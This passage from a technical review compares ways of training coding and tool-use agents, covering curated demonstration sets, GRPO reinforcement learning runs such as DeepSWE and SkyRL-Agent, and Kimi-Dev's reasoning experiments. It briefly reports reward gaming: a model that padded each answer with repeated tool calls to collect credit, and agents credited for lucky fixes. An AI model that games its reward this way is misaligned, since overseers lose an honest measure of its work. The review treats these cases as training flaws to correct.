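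**Some training tasks may overlap with the test.** Xiao and colleagues' example of a user request is a five-step project to build Gomoku, a board game in which players try to get five stones in a row. Task 3 of AgencyBench is the same project in almost the same words. They don't say that this request was in the training set, so they may have borrowed a test task only as an illustration. But they don't mention checking for overlap when they describe how they built the data.

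Such a check would also be useful because some of the training tasks may resemble the test tasks. Xiao and colleagues derived many of their research tasks from a handful of academic papers by members of the team. One of these papers introduced DynToM, a dataset about how people's mental states change over time, which task 5 of AgencyBench uses to compare language models. Another is about finding datasets that fit a description, which is also the goal of task 7. This doesn't prove that the model trained on test tasks, but with only ten tasks in the benchmark, two or three familiar ones could account for a good part of a 28-point gain.

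### STITCH

*Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs* (Huawei CodeArts Model Team, 2026) tested the less-is-more idea on coding agents, with better precautions against leaked solutions. The team used 752 trajectories for Python, 391 for Java and 924 for ArkTS, a language for apps on Huawei's operating system. It removed issues related to the test sets from its training data. During testing, it also blocked web access and the commands that show a project's later history, where an agent might find the real fix.

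The selection method, STITCH, has two stages. A simple statistical model first scores whole trajectories on features such as the share of tool calls that worked, and discards those that score poorly. A language model then divides the remaining trajectories into segments and rates each one. Only text from the highly rated segments counts towards the training loss.

Training with STITCH raised Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B's score on SWE-bench Verified from 26.6% to 43.4%. Ordinary training on successful runs raised it to 34.4%, so selection added nine points here, a large effect.

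The starting score is low compared with the 51.6% that Ahmad and colleagues measured for the same model before any further training. Even after training, the CodeArts team's model scored below that. The team used mini-SWE-agent, a minimal scaffold that accepts only one command per response, and reports that training made the model much more likely to write commands that run and to submit its work. The model seems to have already been a capable agent that needed to learn the conventions of an unfamiliar scaffold.

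Models that began with higher scores gained less. GLM-4.5-Air went from 42.2% to 48.4%, GLM-4.7 from 66.8% to 68.4%, and MiniMax M2.5 from 73.8% to 75.8%. The CodeArts team says the gains for the two largest models aren't highly significant and suggests these models may be close to the benchmark's ceiling. On a Java benchmark of 128 issues, MiniMax M2.5 solved eight more issues after training, raising its score from 37.5% to 43.75%.

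The ArkTS result is different, because the examples seem to have taught the model something it didn't know. There is little public ArkTS code to learn from, and GLM-4.7 often wrote code that is legal in TypeScript, a closely related language, but not in ArkTS. After training on the 924 trajectories, the share of its apps that compiled rose from 42.8% to 61.3%. This is a useful gain from a small dataset, but the model mostly learned language rules, since it could already plan a project and use tools.

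### SWE-Prime

The clearest test of selection is *SWE-Prime* (Zheng, Ye and colleagues, August 2026), whose team includes several members of the CodeArts group. *SWE-Prime* started with 32,161 successful trajectories, all from Qwen3-Coder-480B, and tested whether training on a tenth of them could work better than training on the full set.

They gave each trajectory a score between 0 and 1, averaged over five criteria:

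- The agent looked at the code before its first edit and ran a check after its last one.
- Its tool calls rarely failed, compared with other trajectories.
- It never made the same tool call twice in a row.
- It didn't find the official fix in the project's history.
- Its patch was no larger than the official one.

They grouped the trajectories by type of issue and kept the best from each group, about 3,200 in all. As in STITCH, a language model then rated segments of each trajectory from 0 to 10. Segments rated below 7 stayed in the context, but the model wasn't trained to reproduce them.

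The table shows the results on SWE-bench Verified, in percent.

| Starting model | Untrained | Random 10% | All 32,161 | Best 10%, whole | Best 10%, good segments only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | 25.2 | 26.6 | 36.8 | 34.6 | 39.6 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 40.4 | 39.6 | 41.4 | 43.6 | 51.4 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B | 44.8 | 41.2 | 51.0 | 50.2 | 53.2 |

Selection clearly matters. Training on the best 3,200 or so trajectories beat training on a random set of the same size by 4 to 9 points, even before weak segments were removed. The random set barely helped one model and made the other two slightly worse. All of the trajectories were successful runs, so passing the tests is evidently not enough to make a trajectory worth imitating.

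It's less clear that a small set is better than a large one. When Zheng and colleagues trained on whole trajectories, the best tenth did slightly worse than the full set for two of the three models. The best tenth consistently beat the full set only after they also excluded the weak segments. They didn't try excluding weak segments from all 32,161 trajectories, which might work even better.

Selecting too few trajectories also lowered the score, which fell from 50.2% to 46.2% for Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B when the selection was cut from 10% to 5%. The 5% selection still contained about 1,600 whole trajectories, twenty times as many as LIMI's set.

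Zheng and colleagues chose the 10% share and the threshold of 7 by trying several values with Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B on SWE-bench Verified, so that model's 53.2% is slightly inflated. They kept the same settings for the other two models and for SWE-bench Pro, where training on the selected tenth also beat training on the full set by 2 to 4 points for all three models. The ten-point lead for GLM-4.7-Flash is much larger than the others, and the researchers don't explain why.

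### When quantity mattered more

In *A Systematic Evaluation of Trajectory Data Curation for LoRA Fine-Tuning* (July 2026), Han reached nearly the opposite conclusion, apparently with the same collection of trajectories. Han trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a much smaller model with little ability as an agent. The training used LoRA, a low-compute method that leaves the original weights unchanged and adjusts a small set of added ones.

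Doubling the number of trajectories from 500 to 1,000 lowered the loss by about 12.7%. Choosing the best trajectories instead of random ones lowered it by less than 1% at either size. At 2,000 trajectories, selection lowered the loss by 3.6%, which was statistically significant.

Even that 3.6% may overstate the value of selection. Han measured it on test trajectories in the top tenth by the same quality score used to select the training data. On randomly chosen test trajectories, the two 2,000-trajectory models had almost identical losses, both about 0.394. Selection apparently made the model better at predicting high-scoring trajectories but not trajectories in general.

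Han's study measured loss instead of solved tasks because models of this size solve only about 1% of SWE-bench Verified, too few to compare. Loss shows how well a model predicts recorded runs, and a model can get much better at that and still not work as an agent. None of Han's 16 fine-tuned versions produced tool calls in the correct format, although their loss had fallen by around half or more. Zhou and colleagues had a similar problem with LIMA. A standard measure based on loss did not track answer quality, so they had to choose among versions of the model by hand.

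This may be why Han and Zheng and colleagues disagree. Most tokens in a trajectory are routine, so a habit such as repeating a failed command hardly affects the average loss, but it can easily use up all of an agent's turns. If selection mainly removes bad habits, it would improve the number of solved tasks much more than the loss. The two studies also used very different student models, so this explanation is only a guess.

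How researchers clean the data also matters. *Dependency-Aware Trajectory Refinement for Efficient Multi-Turn Agent Fine-Tuning* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses 6,196 trajectories in which an agent uses search tools to answer questions about images. Removing steps whose results the agent never used raised the student model's accuracy from 48.4% to 50.0%. When a language model instead deleted whatever looked redundant, accuracy fell to 44.3%, about the same as with no fine-tuning. Chen and colleagues suggest that the language model deleted steps that later ones relied on, so the student learned to cite facts it had never looked up.

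A dataset can also be both carefully selected and large. *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026) describes controlled experiments on each of six stages in preparing agent demonstrations, and its largest training set still has 100,000 trajectories. The paper reports that Qwen3-32B, trained on the resulting data, had the highest average score on seven benchmarks of any agent its size trained on open data.

### Refining an agent and creating one

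These studies make a good case that a small, well-chosen dataset can improve a model that is already an agent. It can teach the conventions of a new scaffold, discourage wasteful habits or fill a gap in knowledge, such as the rules of ArkTS. A thousand trajectories may be plenty for this, and 78 may help. The gains seem largest where the model has an obvious, correctable weakness, and shrink to a couple of points for the strongest agents.

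Creating an agent is a different problem, and LIMI provides little evidence about it. LIMA is the better precedent in one respect, because Zhou and colleagues started with a base model that had no training as a chat assistant. No study in this section ran the equivalent experiment for agents, which would take a strong reasoning model with no agentic training and fine-tune it on 78 excellent trajectories.

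The closest evidence is not very encouraging for tiny datasets. Pan and colleagues and Yang and colleagues each trained Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, initially a poor agent, on about 500 trajectories, and it still scored below 30% on SWE-bench Verified. A few hundred trajectories could probably do better with more careful selection and today's teacher models.

Results on Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct, a general model that starts out as a weak agent, allow a rough comparison of selection with quantity. The model scored about 16 points lower after training on Zheng and colleagues' selected trajectories than after training on Ahmad and colleagues' set, which was about thirty times as large. Ahmad and colleagues also used a different teacher and scaffold, which may explain part of the gap, but selection hasn't yet matched quantity on this model.

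An outsider who wants to turn a withheld model into a competent coding agent should still expect to need thousands of demonstrations. The main argument for needing far fewer is that a strong reasoning model may already have most of the necessary skills, as Qwen2.5 had most of the mathematics in LIMO. But LIMI doesn't show whether reasoning ability alone is enough, because its starting model had also learned to act as an agent.

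## Can brief reinforcement learning make an agent without a teacher?

Training on demonstrations requires a teacher, and the student seldom becomes much better than that teacher. Reinforcement learning (RL) requires only tasks that a program can grade and a model that sometimes succeeds at them. In 2025, two teams used RL alone to raise Qwen3-32B's score on SWE-bench Verified from under 25% to about 40%. The runs were brief if measured in updates (200 and 125), but the model made about 100,000 attempts in the first and 64,000 in the second. Weaker starting models usually need some supervised training first, though the training data doesn't have to come from a teacher.

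### Group-relative rewards over many turns

Most of these projects use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) or a close variant. Researchers at DeepSeek introduced GRPO in 2024 for mathematics problems. Much as in the earlier Django example, the model attempts each task several times, and the update favours the attempts that score above the group's average. An attempt's advantage measures how far its reward is above or below that average.

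Golubev, Trofimova and colleagues (2025), in *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning*, write the advantage of attempt $i$ as

$$\hat A_i = \frac{R_i - \bar R}{\sigma_R + \delta}$$

where $R_i$ is its reward, $\bar R$ and $\sigma_R$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards, and $\delta$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If two of eight attempts at the Django bug pass, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43. Each pass then has an advantage of about 1.73 and each failure about −0.58. (Together AI's version for DeepSWE skips the division and compares each attempt only with the other seven, which gives the 6/7 and −2/7 of the earlier example.)

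The update then increases

$$J(\theta) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i}\sum_{t} m_{i,t}\,\min\Big(\rho_{i,t}\,\hat A_i,\;\operatorname{clip}\big(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon_{\text{low}},\,1+\varepsilon_{\text{high}}\big)\,\hat A_i\Big)$$

The mask $m_{i,t}$ excludes tool outputs, as in supervised fine-tuning (SFT), and $M$ is the number of tokens it keeps. The ratio $\rho_{i,t}$ is the token's probability under the new weights divided by its probability under the weights that produced the attempt. It starts at 1. Once it exceeds $1+\varepsilon_{\text{high}}$ for a token with a positive advantage, raising it further doesn't increase the objective, which limits how much one lucky attempt can change the model. Golubev and colleagues began with limits of 0.8 and 1.3 on this ratio.

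An attempt at a mathematics problem is one unbroken answer, whereas tool outputs interrupt an agent's attempt dozens of times. The only change this requires in the formula is a mask over those outputs. The engineering changes much more. Together AI had to run 512 isolated copies of software projects at once, which crashed the program managing them until the team spread the work over a cluster.

Long runs also make it harder to tell which actions mattered, because every token in a run gets the same advantage. If an agent finds the right file but fails because of a bad edit, the update discourages the search along with the edit. This should average out over many attempts, since runs that find the right file pass more often, but the training signal is noisy.

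Some newer methods reward individual steps. *Dense Process Supervision for Search Agents via Fact Utility Estimation* (2026) describes a search agent that writes down each fact it finds. The trainer estimates how often runs containing that fact end in a correct answer, then rewards the steps that led to facts with above-average estimates for the group. A 7B agent trained this way gave exactly the right answer to 51.2% of questions, averaged over seven benchmarks, 3.2 percentage points more than the strongest earlier method.

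### How often a group is useful

A group teaches the model nothing if its attempts all fail, as noted earlier, or if they all pass. Suppose the model solves each task with probability $p$, independently on each attempt. The probability that a group of eight contains both passes and failures is

$$P(\text{mixed}) = 1-(1-p)^8-p^8$$

At $p = 0.23$, about where DeepSWE started, this comes to 88%. At $p = 0.01$ it is 8%, so the weaker model needs about eleven times as many attempts to get the same number of useful groups. Most groups are useless when $p$ is below about 0.08. The probability of a useful group peaks at 99% when $p$ is one half, and falls again as the model learns to pass every time.

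This calculation assumes that $p$ is the same for every task, which is far from true. *PATS* (2026) gives the formula for groups of any size and warns that real tasks differ in difficulty. The chance of a mixed group is a concave function of $p$, so these differences always make mixed groups rarer than the formula predicts from the average success rate. In the extreme case, a model that solves the same 23% of tasks every time and never solves the others would produce no mixed groups.

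The difference is large in practice. Golubev and colleagues ran several models ten times on each task in SWE-bench Verified. The third column shows how many tasks each model would have solved at least once if all tasks had been equally hard for it.

| Model | Solved per attempt | Solved at least once in ten, if equally hard | Solved at least once in ten, measured |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-72B, untrained | 11.4% | 70% | 31.0% |
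| Qwen2.5-72B, after training on its own successes | 20.5% | 90% | 43.0% |
| Qwen3-32B, non-thinking mode | 20.4% | 90% | 44.0% |

A group can be mixed only if the model solves the task at least once. So on tasks like these, more than half of the groups of ten would be useless for each of the three models, even the two with success rates above 20%.

Waste on this scale is common and doesn't prevent learning. *EP-GRPO* (2026) analyses a run on mathematics problems that used groups of eight. In that run, 58.8% of the 16,882 training steps produced no difference in reward. The share rose from 53.6% early in the run to 61.8% near the end, presumably because the model came to solve more of the problems on every attempt.

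Trainers can reduce the waste by choosing tasks of suitable difficulty. Partway through their run, Golubev and colleagues dropped the tasks their model had never solved and those it solved at least two thirds of the time, leaving 2,028 of the 7,249. But choosing tasks helps only if the model solves some of them.

### DeepSWE

DeepSWE is the best-known case of an agent made by RL alone. Together AI and Agentica trained Qwen3-32B in thinking mode, in which it reasons before each action, on 4,500 tasks from Jain and colleagues' R2E-Gym collection. They left out every project that also appears in SWE-bench Verified. A patch earned a reward only if it passed a selection of the project's tests within five minutes. After 200 updates, the model's score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 23% to 42.2%. Agentica's model card, *DeepSWE-Preview*, confirms that they used no SFT. The weights are free to download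 under a permissive licence.

DeepSWE made roughly 102,000 attempts, each taking about five and a half minutes of one processor's time. Yang and colleagues reached a similar score, 40.2%, by training a different 32B model on a teacher's demonstrations. The teacher made 17,906 attempts to produce them, just over a sixth as many as DeepSWE.

Together AI reports that the model began to think about unusual inputs after fixing a bug, and to find and run the project's existing tests. It also learned to use about 2,000 tokens of thought on a hard step, such as working out the cause of a bug, and only 100 or 200 on opening a file. These are selected anecdotes, but training did not directly reward any of these habits.

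Several other experiments failed:

- **SFT before RL.** The team fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on runs from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 4 Sonnet, with and without the written reasoning, and then applied RL to the four resulting models. None had improved after 100 updates.
- **Non-thinking mode.** RL on the same model with its reasoning switched off brought only limited gains.
- **Other tasks.** The two task collections mentioned earlier, on which RL helped little, were Yang and colleagues' SWE-smith and Pan and colleagues' SWE-Gym.

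The first failure is the most surprising because other teams routinely use SFT before RL. The fine-tuned models were only slightly worse than Yang and colleagues' model, so they began RL close to DeepSWE's final score. Their attempts may also have become too uniform. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) links excessive SFT to a loss of variety in the model's attempts during RL, and found that 85% of groups of attempts gave no learning signal at the worst point of training. Together AI didn't report whether this happened to its models.

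This failure doesn't always happen. Song and colleagues applied RL to their fine-tuned 32B model and raised its score from 57.8% to 61.4%. RL added much less than it did for DeepSWE, but their model started out far better.

The failure in non-thinking mode fits the idea that a reasoning model needs less training to become an agent. It is weak evidence, though, because Together AI gives no scores for that run and suspects the model may have been too small.

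### SkyRL-Agent

Cao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SkyRL-Agent*, trained the same starting model on 4,500 tasks from the same collection. Their agent, SA-SWE-32B, rose from 24.4% to 39.4% in 125 updates of 512 attempts each. The run took 4,601 H100-hours, about half the 9,180 they report for DeepSWE. They tested DeepSWE in their own simple scaffold, where it scored 36.4%. The three-point difference is within the noise for single runs on 500 tasks, so the two agents are probably about equally good.

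Some of the saving came from better scheduling. The system prepared projects and ran tests for some attempts while the processors were busy with others, which made it 1.55 times as fast as a simpler arrangement. The rest came from making early success more likely. Qwen3-32B struggled to find the relevant code and tended to read files from top to bottom, so Cao and colleagues gave it a search tool that uses the structure of programs and suggests what to look for next. With only a command line, the model left about 50 of the 64 tasks in a batch unsolved.

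They also added hints to the tool outputs. The model got an explanation of its mistake when it wrote an invalid call, and a warning when it was about to run out of turns. So SA-SWE-32B had no teacher model, but people had written some teaching into its tools. When Cao and colleagues removed the search tool at test time, the agent did about as well, apparently because it had learned to search with ordinary commands.

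The same software was less successful with a smaller model. Cao and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 32 tasks that involved operating a desktop computer. Its reward on those tasks rose steadily, but its score on other tasks barely changed. They also trained it to research questions on the web, where its score rose from 12.6% to 18.8% according to a lenient grading model, but only from 9.2% to 10.2% or 11.0% according to a stricter one. An earlier 14B coding agent from the same project improved only from 18.0% to 21.6%.

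### Qwen2.5-72B and its own successes

Golubev and colleagues started with a worse agent, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, which isn't a reasoning model. It solved 11.4% of SWE-bench Verified, and its main problem was formatting. The scaffold required one clearly marked command per turn, but the model sometimes explained its next step without marking the command, and sometimes wrote several commands at once.

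The team fixed this without a teacher. They ran the model ten times on each of 7,249 tasks and kept the 6,548 attempts that passed the tests, about 9% of all attempts. During these runs, the prompt included one worked example of an agent repairing a short program that prints prime numbers. They then fine-tuned the model on its own successes, masking any turn with a formatting error. Its score rose to 20.5% without the example in the prompt.

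RL came next, with groups of ten attempts. The score reached 35.7% with a limit of 40 turns and about 65,000 tokens per attempt, then 39.0% after further training on harder tasks with both limits doubled. The run used a cluster of 128 H200 processors and took more than 100 rounds of 1,000 to 3,000 attempts each, so it too involved well over 100,000 attempts.

RL expanded the set of tasks the model could solve, rather than only making it more consistent at tasks it already solved occasionally. During the first stage, the share of tasks it solved at least once in ten attempts rose from 43.0% to 54.6%, with the context limit unchanged. The model's formatting training came before this stage, so it can't explain the increase. However, the model might already have been able to solve some of the new tasks before this stage if given twenty or fifty attempts.

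Self-training worked much less well for Pan and colleagues, lowering their model's score. Golubev and colleagues had over seven times as many successes to train on, and their model had an obvious fault that training on correctly formatted turns could fix. These differences may explain most of the gap, but the models and scaffolds also differ.

DeepSWE-era recipes conflict on how to treat attempts that run out of time, turns or context. Together AI and Cao and colleagues exclude them from the update. Together AI found that this prevented or delayed a collapse in reward for Qwen3-14B, and suggests that an agent can otherwise earn credit for a lucky fix followed by aimless edits. Golubev and colleagues kept these attempts and reduced the reward as the number of turns grew. They warn that many overlong attempts are loops, and that if the trainer discards them, the model is never penalized for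 looping and may do it more often.

### Short RL for tool use

Experiments outside software are often smaller, which makes it easier to compare RL with and without SFT. In *One Policy Is Enough*, Dariani, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained three small models to answer chemistry questions using calculators and databases. A typical question takes about three tool calls, and later calls often use the results of earlier ones. RL ran for 100 steps with groups of five, and SFT used 1,394 worked solutions. The table shows the share of 200 test questions that each model answered correctly.

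| Starting model | Untrained | RL only | SFT only | SFT, then RL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 54.0% | 60.0% | 65.5% | 68.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 24.5% | 62.5% | 69.5% | 64.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 53.0% | 57.0% | 65.5% | 68.0% |

RL alone improved all three models and turned Llama from a very poor tool user into a decent one, but SFT alone scored 5.5 to 8.5 points higher on each. The comparison is a little unfair to RL because its reward checked only the tool calls, while the worked solutions used for SFT also showed how to write up the answer. On choosing the right tools, RL alone nearly matched SFT for the two larger models but was about nine points behind for Qwen3-4B.

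RL taught the models to correct a failed call and try again after an error message, a behavior the worked solutions don't show because they contain no failed calls.

The reward has to be hard to cheat. One version of the reward that Dariani and colleagues used to train Qwen2.5-7B credited correct calls but didn't penalise extra ones. The model learned to make about 18 calls per question, half of them repeats, and in 97% of cases it ran out of calls before answering. Adding a penalty for unnecessary calls fixed this.

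RL can also take a model past the strongest available systems on a narrow task. Sun, Shi and He (2026), in *TRACE*, built a simulator of online advertising campaigns in which they could secretly introduce a problem, such as an item going out of stock. The agent investigates with database queries and Python, and a program checks its diagnosis against the hidden cause. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B got 15.9% of 235 test cases fully right before training, 63.7% after SFT and 75.7% after RL. The best model without special training, Claude Opus 5, got 68.6%, so Qwen passed it only after RL. The trained model also made about half as many tool calls as before training. However, the test cases came from the same simulator as the training cases.

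### Why tool-use RL can collapse

RL sometimes makes a model worse at using tools. In *Why Multi-Step Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Collapses and How Supervisory Signals Fix It*, Hao, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained two very small models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen3-1.7B, on 300 questions that need several tool calls. Under GRPO alone, Qwen2.5's average score fell from 3.5% to zero and Qwen3's fell from 12.5% to 1.5%.

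The researchers traced the breakdown to a few control tokens, the special markers that show where a tool call begins or a turn ends. Early in training, the 1.5B model kept tool calls and ordinary replies separate. Later, stray markers appeared in the middle of its replies. By the end, it mostly produced the marker that opens a tool call, followed immediately by the marker that ends the turn. RL had raised the probability of these markers so much that the model produced little else.

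The collapsed 1.5B model could still use tools when the prompt didn't trigger the broken pattern, so the underlying skill seems to have survived. Hao and colleagues gave the model questions from another benchmark in two formats. In the format used for training, it scored zero, while the untrained model scored 31.6%. In the other benchmark's own format, it scored 24.75%, almost as much as the untrained model's 26.0%.

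They then tried several ways of adding supervision:

| Training | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen3-1.7B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 3.5% | 12.5% |
| GRPO only | 0% | 1.5% |
| SFT only | 16.75% | 20% |
| SFT, then GRPO | 17.25% | 0% |
| GRPO alternating with SFT on failed questions | 20.0% | 23.25% |
| The same, plus written critiques | 25.75% | 19.5% |

A warm start prevented the collapse in one model but only postponed it in the other. Alternating between RL and SFT worked for both. Whenever all the model's attempts at a question failed, the trainers added the correct solution to the next round of SFT, so the model kept seeing well-formed tool calls. In the last version, the model also learned from another language model's critiques of its attempts. For Qwen3-1.7B, though, the best of these methods beat plain SFT by only about three points.

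Supervision also taught the models one way of writing tool calls but made them worse at others. In the unfamiliar format, the 1.5B model's score fell from 26% to zero after SFT alone, and to 8.75% and 12% after the two alternating methods.

It isn't clear how far these results apply to larger models. Cao and colleagues and Golubev and colleagues trained models about 20 to 50 times as large and reported no such collapse. Some of the instability in Qwen3-1.7B may also come from the set-up. Hao and colleagues turned off its reasoning by inserting an empty thought before each action, but removed that thought when they calculated the updates. Golubev and colleagues had trouble with a different mismatch, after a software upgrade began to exclude unlikely tokens during the attempts but not during the updates. Scores rose, fell after 5 to 10 rounds, and recovered once the team fixed the sampling.

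### When a warm start is needed

RL alone is most likely to fail when the model can't reliably write a tool call. In *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026), a raw pretrained model wrote too few valid calls for RL to improve it, while a version with prior SFT learned steadily. *Small Model as Master Orchestrator* (2026) describes a similar problem and adds that a model whose calls keep failing may learn to avoid tools and answer directly. In *VepAgent* (2026), a project on predicting events in videos, the model also called its tools less and less often until the researchers added SFT before RL.

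However, a warm start doesn't always help, even for small models. Du, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B on tool use in *PACT*. Plain GRPO hardly changed the models' average scores over three benchmarks, and plain SFT lowered them. An RL method that evaluates individual steps raised the 4B model from 25.9% to 32.7%, and running SFT first made no difference. The best result, 35.8%, came from using expert examples throughout RL instead of only before it.

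The examples can also teach a model habits that don't help on new tasks. In *Beyond Corrected Actions* (2026), a 4B model that first imitated an expert earned more reward in training than one that went straight to RL, but did no better on new tasks. The researchers suspect that it had picked up patterns specific to the training tasks, which RL then strengthened. A model first trained on written critiques did better, and needed only about 60 of the 300 RL steps to match the best result of the model that went straight to RL.

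RL alone was enough to turn Qwen3-32B into a bug-fixing agent, but the model could already operate a scaffold and solve almost a quarter of the benchmark. Its earlier training may have helped, since *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) found that RL was more stable and more effective after pretraining that included agentic data. A model that succeeds occasionally but often garbles its commands needs a warm start before RL, and training on its own successful attempts may be enough. If a model never succeeds, it has no successful attempts to learn from, so someone has to supply demonstrations, easier tasks or better tools.

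Even where RL alone works, demonstrations have taken the same model further. Together AI's later CoderForge demonstrations raised Qwen3-32B to 59.4%, though this took about 155,000 of them. An outsider with a mid-sized model would therefore do better to start with demonstrations and use RL afterwards. RL matters more to someone with a withheld model that reasons better than any available teacher. Imitating a weaker agent might teach such a model to use the tools, but the model would probably need RL to surpass its teacher as an agent.

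## Does a stronger reasoner need fewer demonstrations?

A model that already reasons well about code seems to need far fewer demonstrations to become an agent, but it's unclear how much of this is due to its reasoning. The strong models in *Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs* improved with small training sets, but they were already agents. A better test is to give the same demonstrations to several versions of one model that differ in how much they have learned to reason.

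Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Kimi-Dev* at Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer. Their most heavily trained version matched, after 100 trajectories, the score the base model reached after 5,016.

### Fixing bugs without an agent

Some bug-fixing systems have no agent loop. Agentless, a method from 2024, breaks the job into fixed steps that a program runs in order. The program gives the model the bug report and a list of the project's files, and prompts it to name the files that need editing. It then pastes the full text of those files into a new prompt for the model to identify and rewrite the lines to replace. Moonshot's version adds two prompts for a test that reproduces the bug.

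For the Django username bug, the program would prompt the model for the location of the check, then give it `validators.py` and prompt it for the edit. The model would have both faulty patterns in its context at once, but it would never choose a tool, run a command or decide whether to continue.

Training on these steps is closer to training on mathematics problems than to training an agent, because each question gets one long answer and one score. The model also learns where bugs tend to be and how programmers usually fix them, so the training isn't purely in reasoning.

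The Kimi-Dev team began with Qwen2.5-72B-Base and trained it in three stages, which gave four versions to compare:

| Version | Training added at this stage |
| --- | --- |
| Base | None |
| Mid-trained | About 150 billion tokens of GitHub bug fixes and synthetic data |
| SFT | Long reasoning by DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, about finding and fixing bugs |
| RL | Practice at writing the edit, with a reward only if the patch passes the tests |

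During RL, the model's answers grew longer as its scores rose, as often happens in RL on mathematics. The finished model solved 48.0% of SWE-bench Verified with one patch and one test per task. It solved 60.4% when it wrote 40 patches and 40 tests per task and the program picked the patch that did best on the tests.

### A 48-fold saving

The team then fine-tuned all four versions on the SWE-smith trajectories, in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet repairs artificially broken projects. They shuffled the 5,016 trajectories and took subsets of 100, 200, 500, 1,000 and 2,000, each containing the smaller ones. They also tested every version with no fine-tuning and after a single update.

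The base version got its best score from the full set. The RL version needed only the 100-trajectory subset to match it. Measured in training tokens, the ratio is

$$\frac{1.5 \times 2^{28}}{2^{23}} = 1.5 \times 2^{5} = 48$$

or about 403 million tokens against 8.4 million. (That is some 80,000 tokens per trajectory, more than the 64,000 the team allowed in training, so the totals probably count repeated passes.) The single update used $2^{21}$ tokens. If the other updates were the same size, the RL version caught up with the base version's best score in about four.

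The factor of 48 is approximate. The difference between two scores is uncertain by about three points, which corresponds to a factor of 1.8 in data at the earlier rate of 3.6 points per doubling, so the true ratio could easily be anywhere from 27 to 86. The team also tested nothing between a single update and 100 trajectories, so the RL version might have needed fewer than 100.

Before any fine-tuning, the SFT version was a better agent than the RL version. The team suspects that RL had tied the model too closely to the Agentless format. The SFT version then got much worse when fine-tuned on 200 trajectories, but recovered with more. The team suggests that it memorized a narrow set of examples, while the RL version had more transferable skills to build on. That may be right, but a dip at one data size could also come from an unlucky training run.

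The mid-trained version was well behind the SFT and RL versions before fine-tuning and after a single update. By 200 trajectories it had roughly caught up, without either of the two stages that most directly trained long reasoning. **Most of the 48-fold reduction in trajectories needed therefore seems to come from mid-training**, and the later stages may have reduced the number by only another hundred or so. Mid-training taught the model a great deal about bugs and included some synthetic reasoning and some simulated agent runs, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of reasoning.

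Mid-training used about 380 times as many tokens as the demonstrations it helped make unnecessary, though an outsider who downloads the finished model doesn't have to repeat that training.

Trained on all 5,016 trajectories, the RL version solved 48.6% of SWE-bench Verified in a single attempt. The original SWE-smith student scored 40.2% with the same data but had less than half as many parameters.

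The advantage was less durable on SWE-bench-Live, which uses more recent issues, and SWE-bench Multilingual, which covers nine programming languages. On both, the SFT and RL versions did better when demonstrations were scarce, but the base and mid-trained versions came close when there were more.

### From long reasoning to many turns

The Kimi-Dev team suspected that a model trained to reason at length would also make better use of a long run. To test this, they limited the turns available to the four agents trained on the full set and counted the tasks each solved at least once in three attempts. The base version gained little beyond about 50 turns, the mid-trained version beyond 60 and the SFT version beyond 70, while the RL version was still improving after 70.

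All four agents had learned from the same demonstrations, so the difference must come from their earlier training. The team thinks long reasoning trains a model to reconsider its first answer and look for alternatives, which also helps after a failed test. But mid-training accounts for part of the effect, since it had already raised the limit from 50 turns to 60.

The team also looked at each run after the agent had finished its first fix but before it had tested it. The counts cover three attempts at each of 500 tasks, for a total of 1,500.

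| | Base version | RL version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First fix already correct | 484 | 605 |
| Added by the end of the run | 94 | 113 |
| Solved in total | 578 (39%) | 718 (48%) |

The RL version solved 140 more attempts than the base version, with 121 of those coming from better first fixes and 19 from later turns. **Most of the advantage is better bug fixing, the skill that the Agentless training targeted directly.** The RL version also shows some sign of better persistence, since its later turns corrected about 13% of its wrong first fixes, compared with 9% for the base version. These later gains are only a rough measure of reflection, because they also depend on how well the agent writes tests, and because a language model decided where each stage began.

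The totals also put the 48-fold figure in context. If the base version's best score was about 39%, the RL version roughly matched it with 100 trajectories and gained about ten more points from the other 4,900 or so.

A bug in SymPy, a Python library for algebra, illustrates persistence. Python objects normally carry a dictionary of their attributes. A class can omit this dictionary by declaring `__slots__`, but only if its parent classes do the same. After an update, SymPy's symbols had the dictionary again, and the person who reported the bug guessed that a parent class had lost its declaration. In 40 attempts with the Agentless method, Kimi-Dev never found the right file.

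All four agents wrote a short script that reproduced the bug, made a wrong first fix, and learned from the script that the bug was still there. The agents built on the base, mid-trained and SFT versions then tried other wrong files. The agent built on the RL version wrote a second script that listed every parent class and checked each for `__slots__`. One class, `Printable`, had none, and adding an empty declaration fixed the bug. The agent loop made this fix possible by showing that the first one had failed, but the other three agents couldn't use the same information.

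### Why the same data barely helped Qwen3-32B

Reasoning ability wasn't enough to make the SWE-smith trajectories work well on Qwen3-32B. When Shen and colleagues trained it on 4,776 of them, its score rose only from 24.4% to 25.3%. Qwen2.5-32B, an older model that isn't a reasoning model, reached 32.6% with 6,402. They don't give its starting score, but the coding version of the same model began at about 7%, so the older model probably started much lower than Qwen3-32B, even though it finished higher.

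They also trained Qwen3-32B on their own trajectories, which lets us test some explanations. All of these scores were measured with a context of 32,000 tokens.

| Training data for Qwen3-32B | Teacher | Trajectories | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | 0 | 24.4% |
| SWE-smith | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 4,776 | 25.3% |
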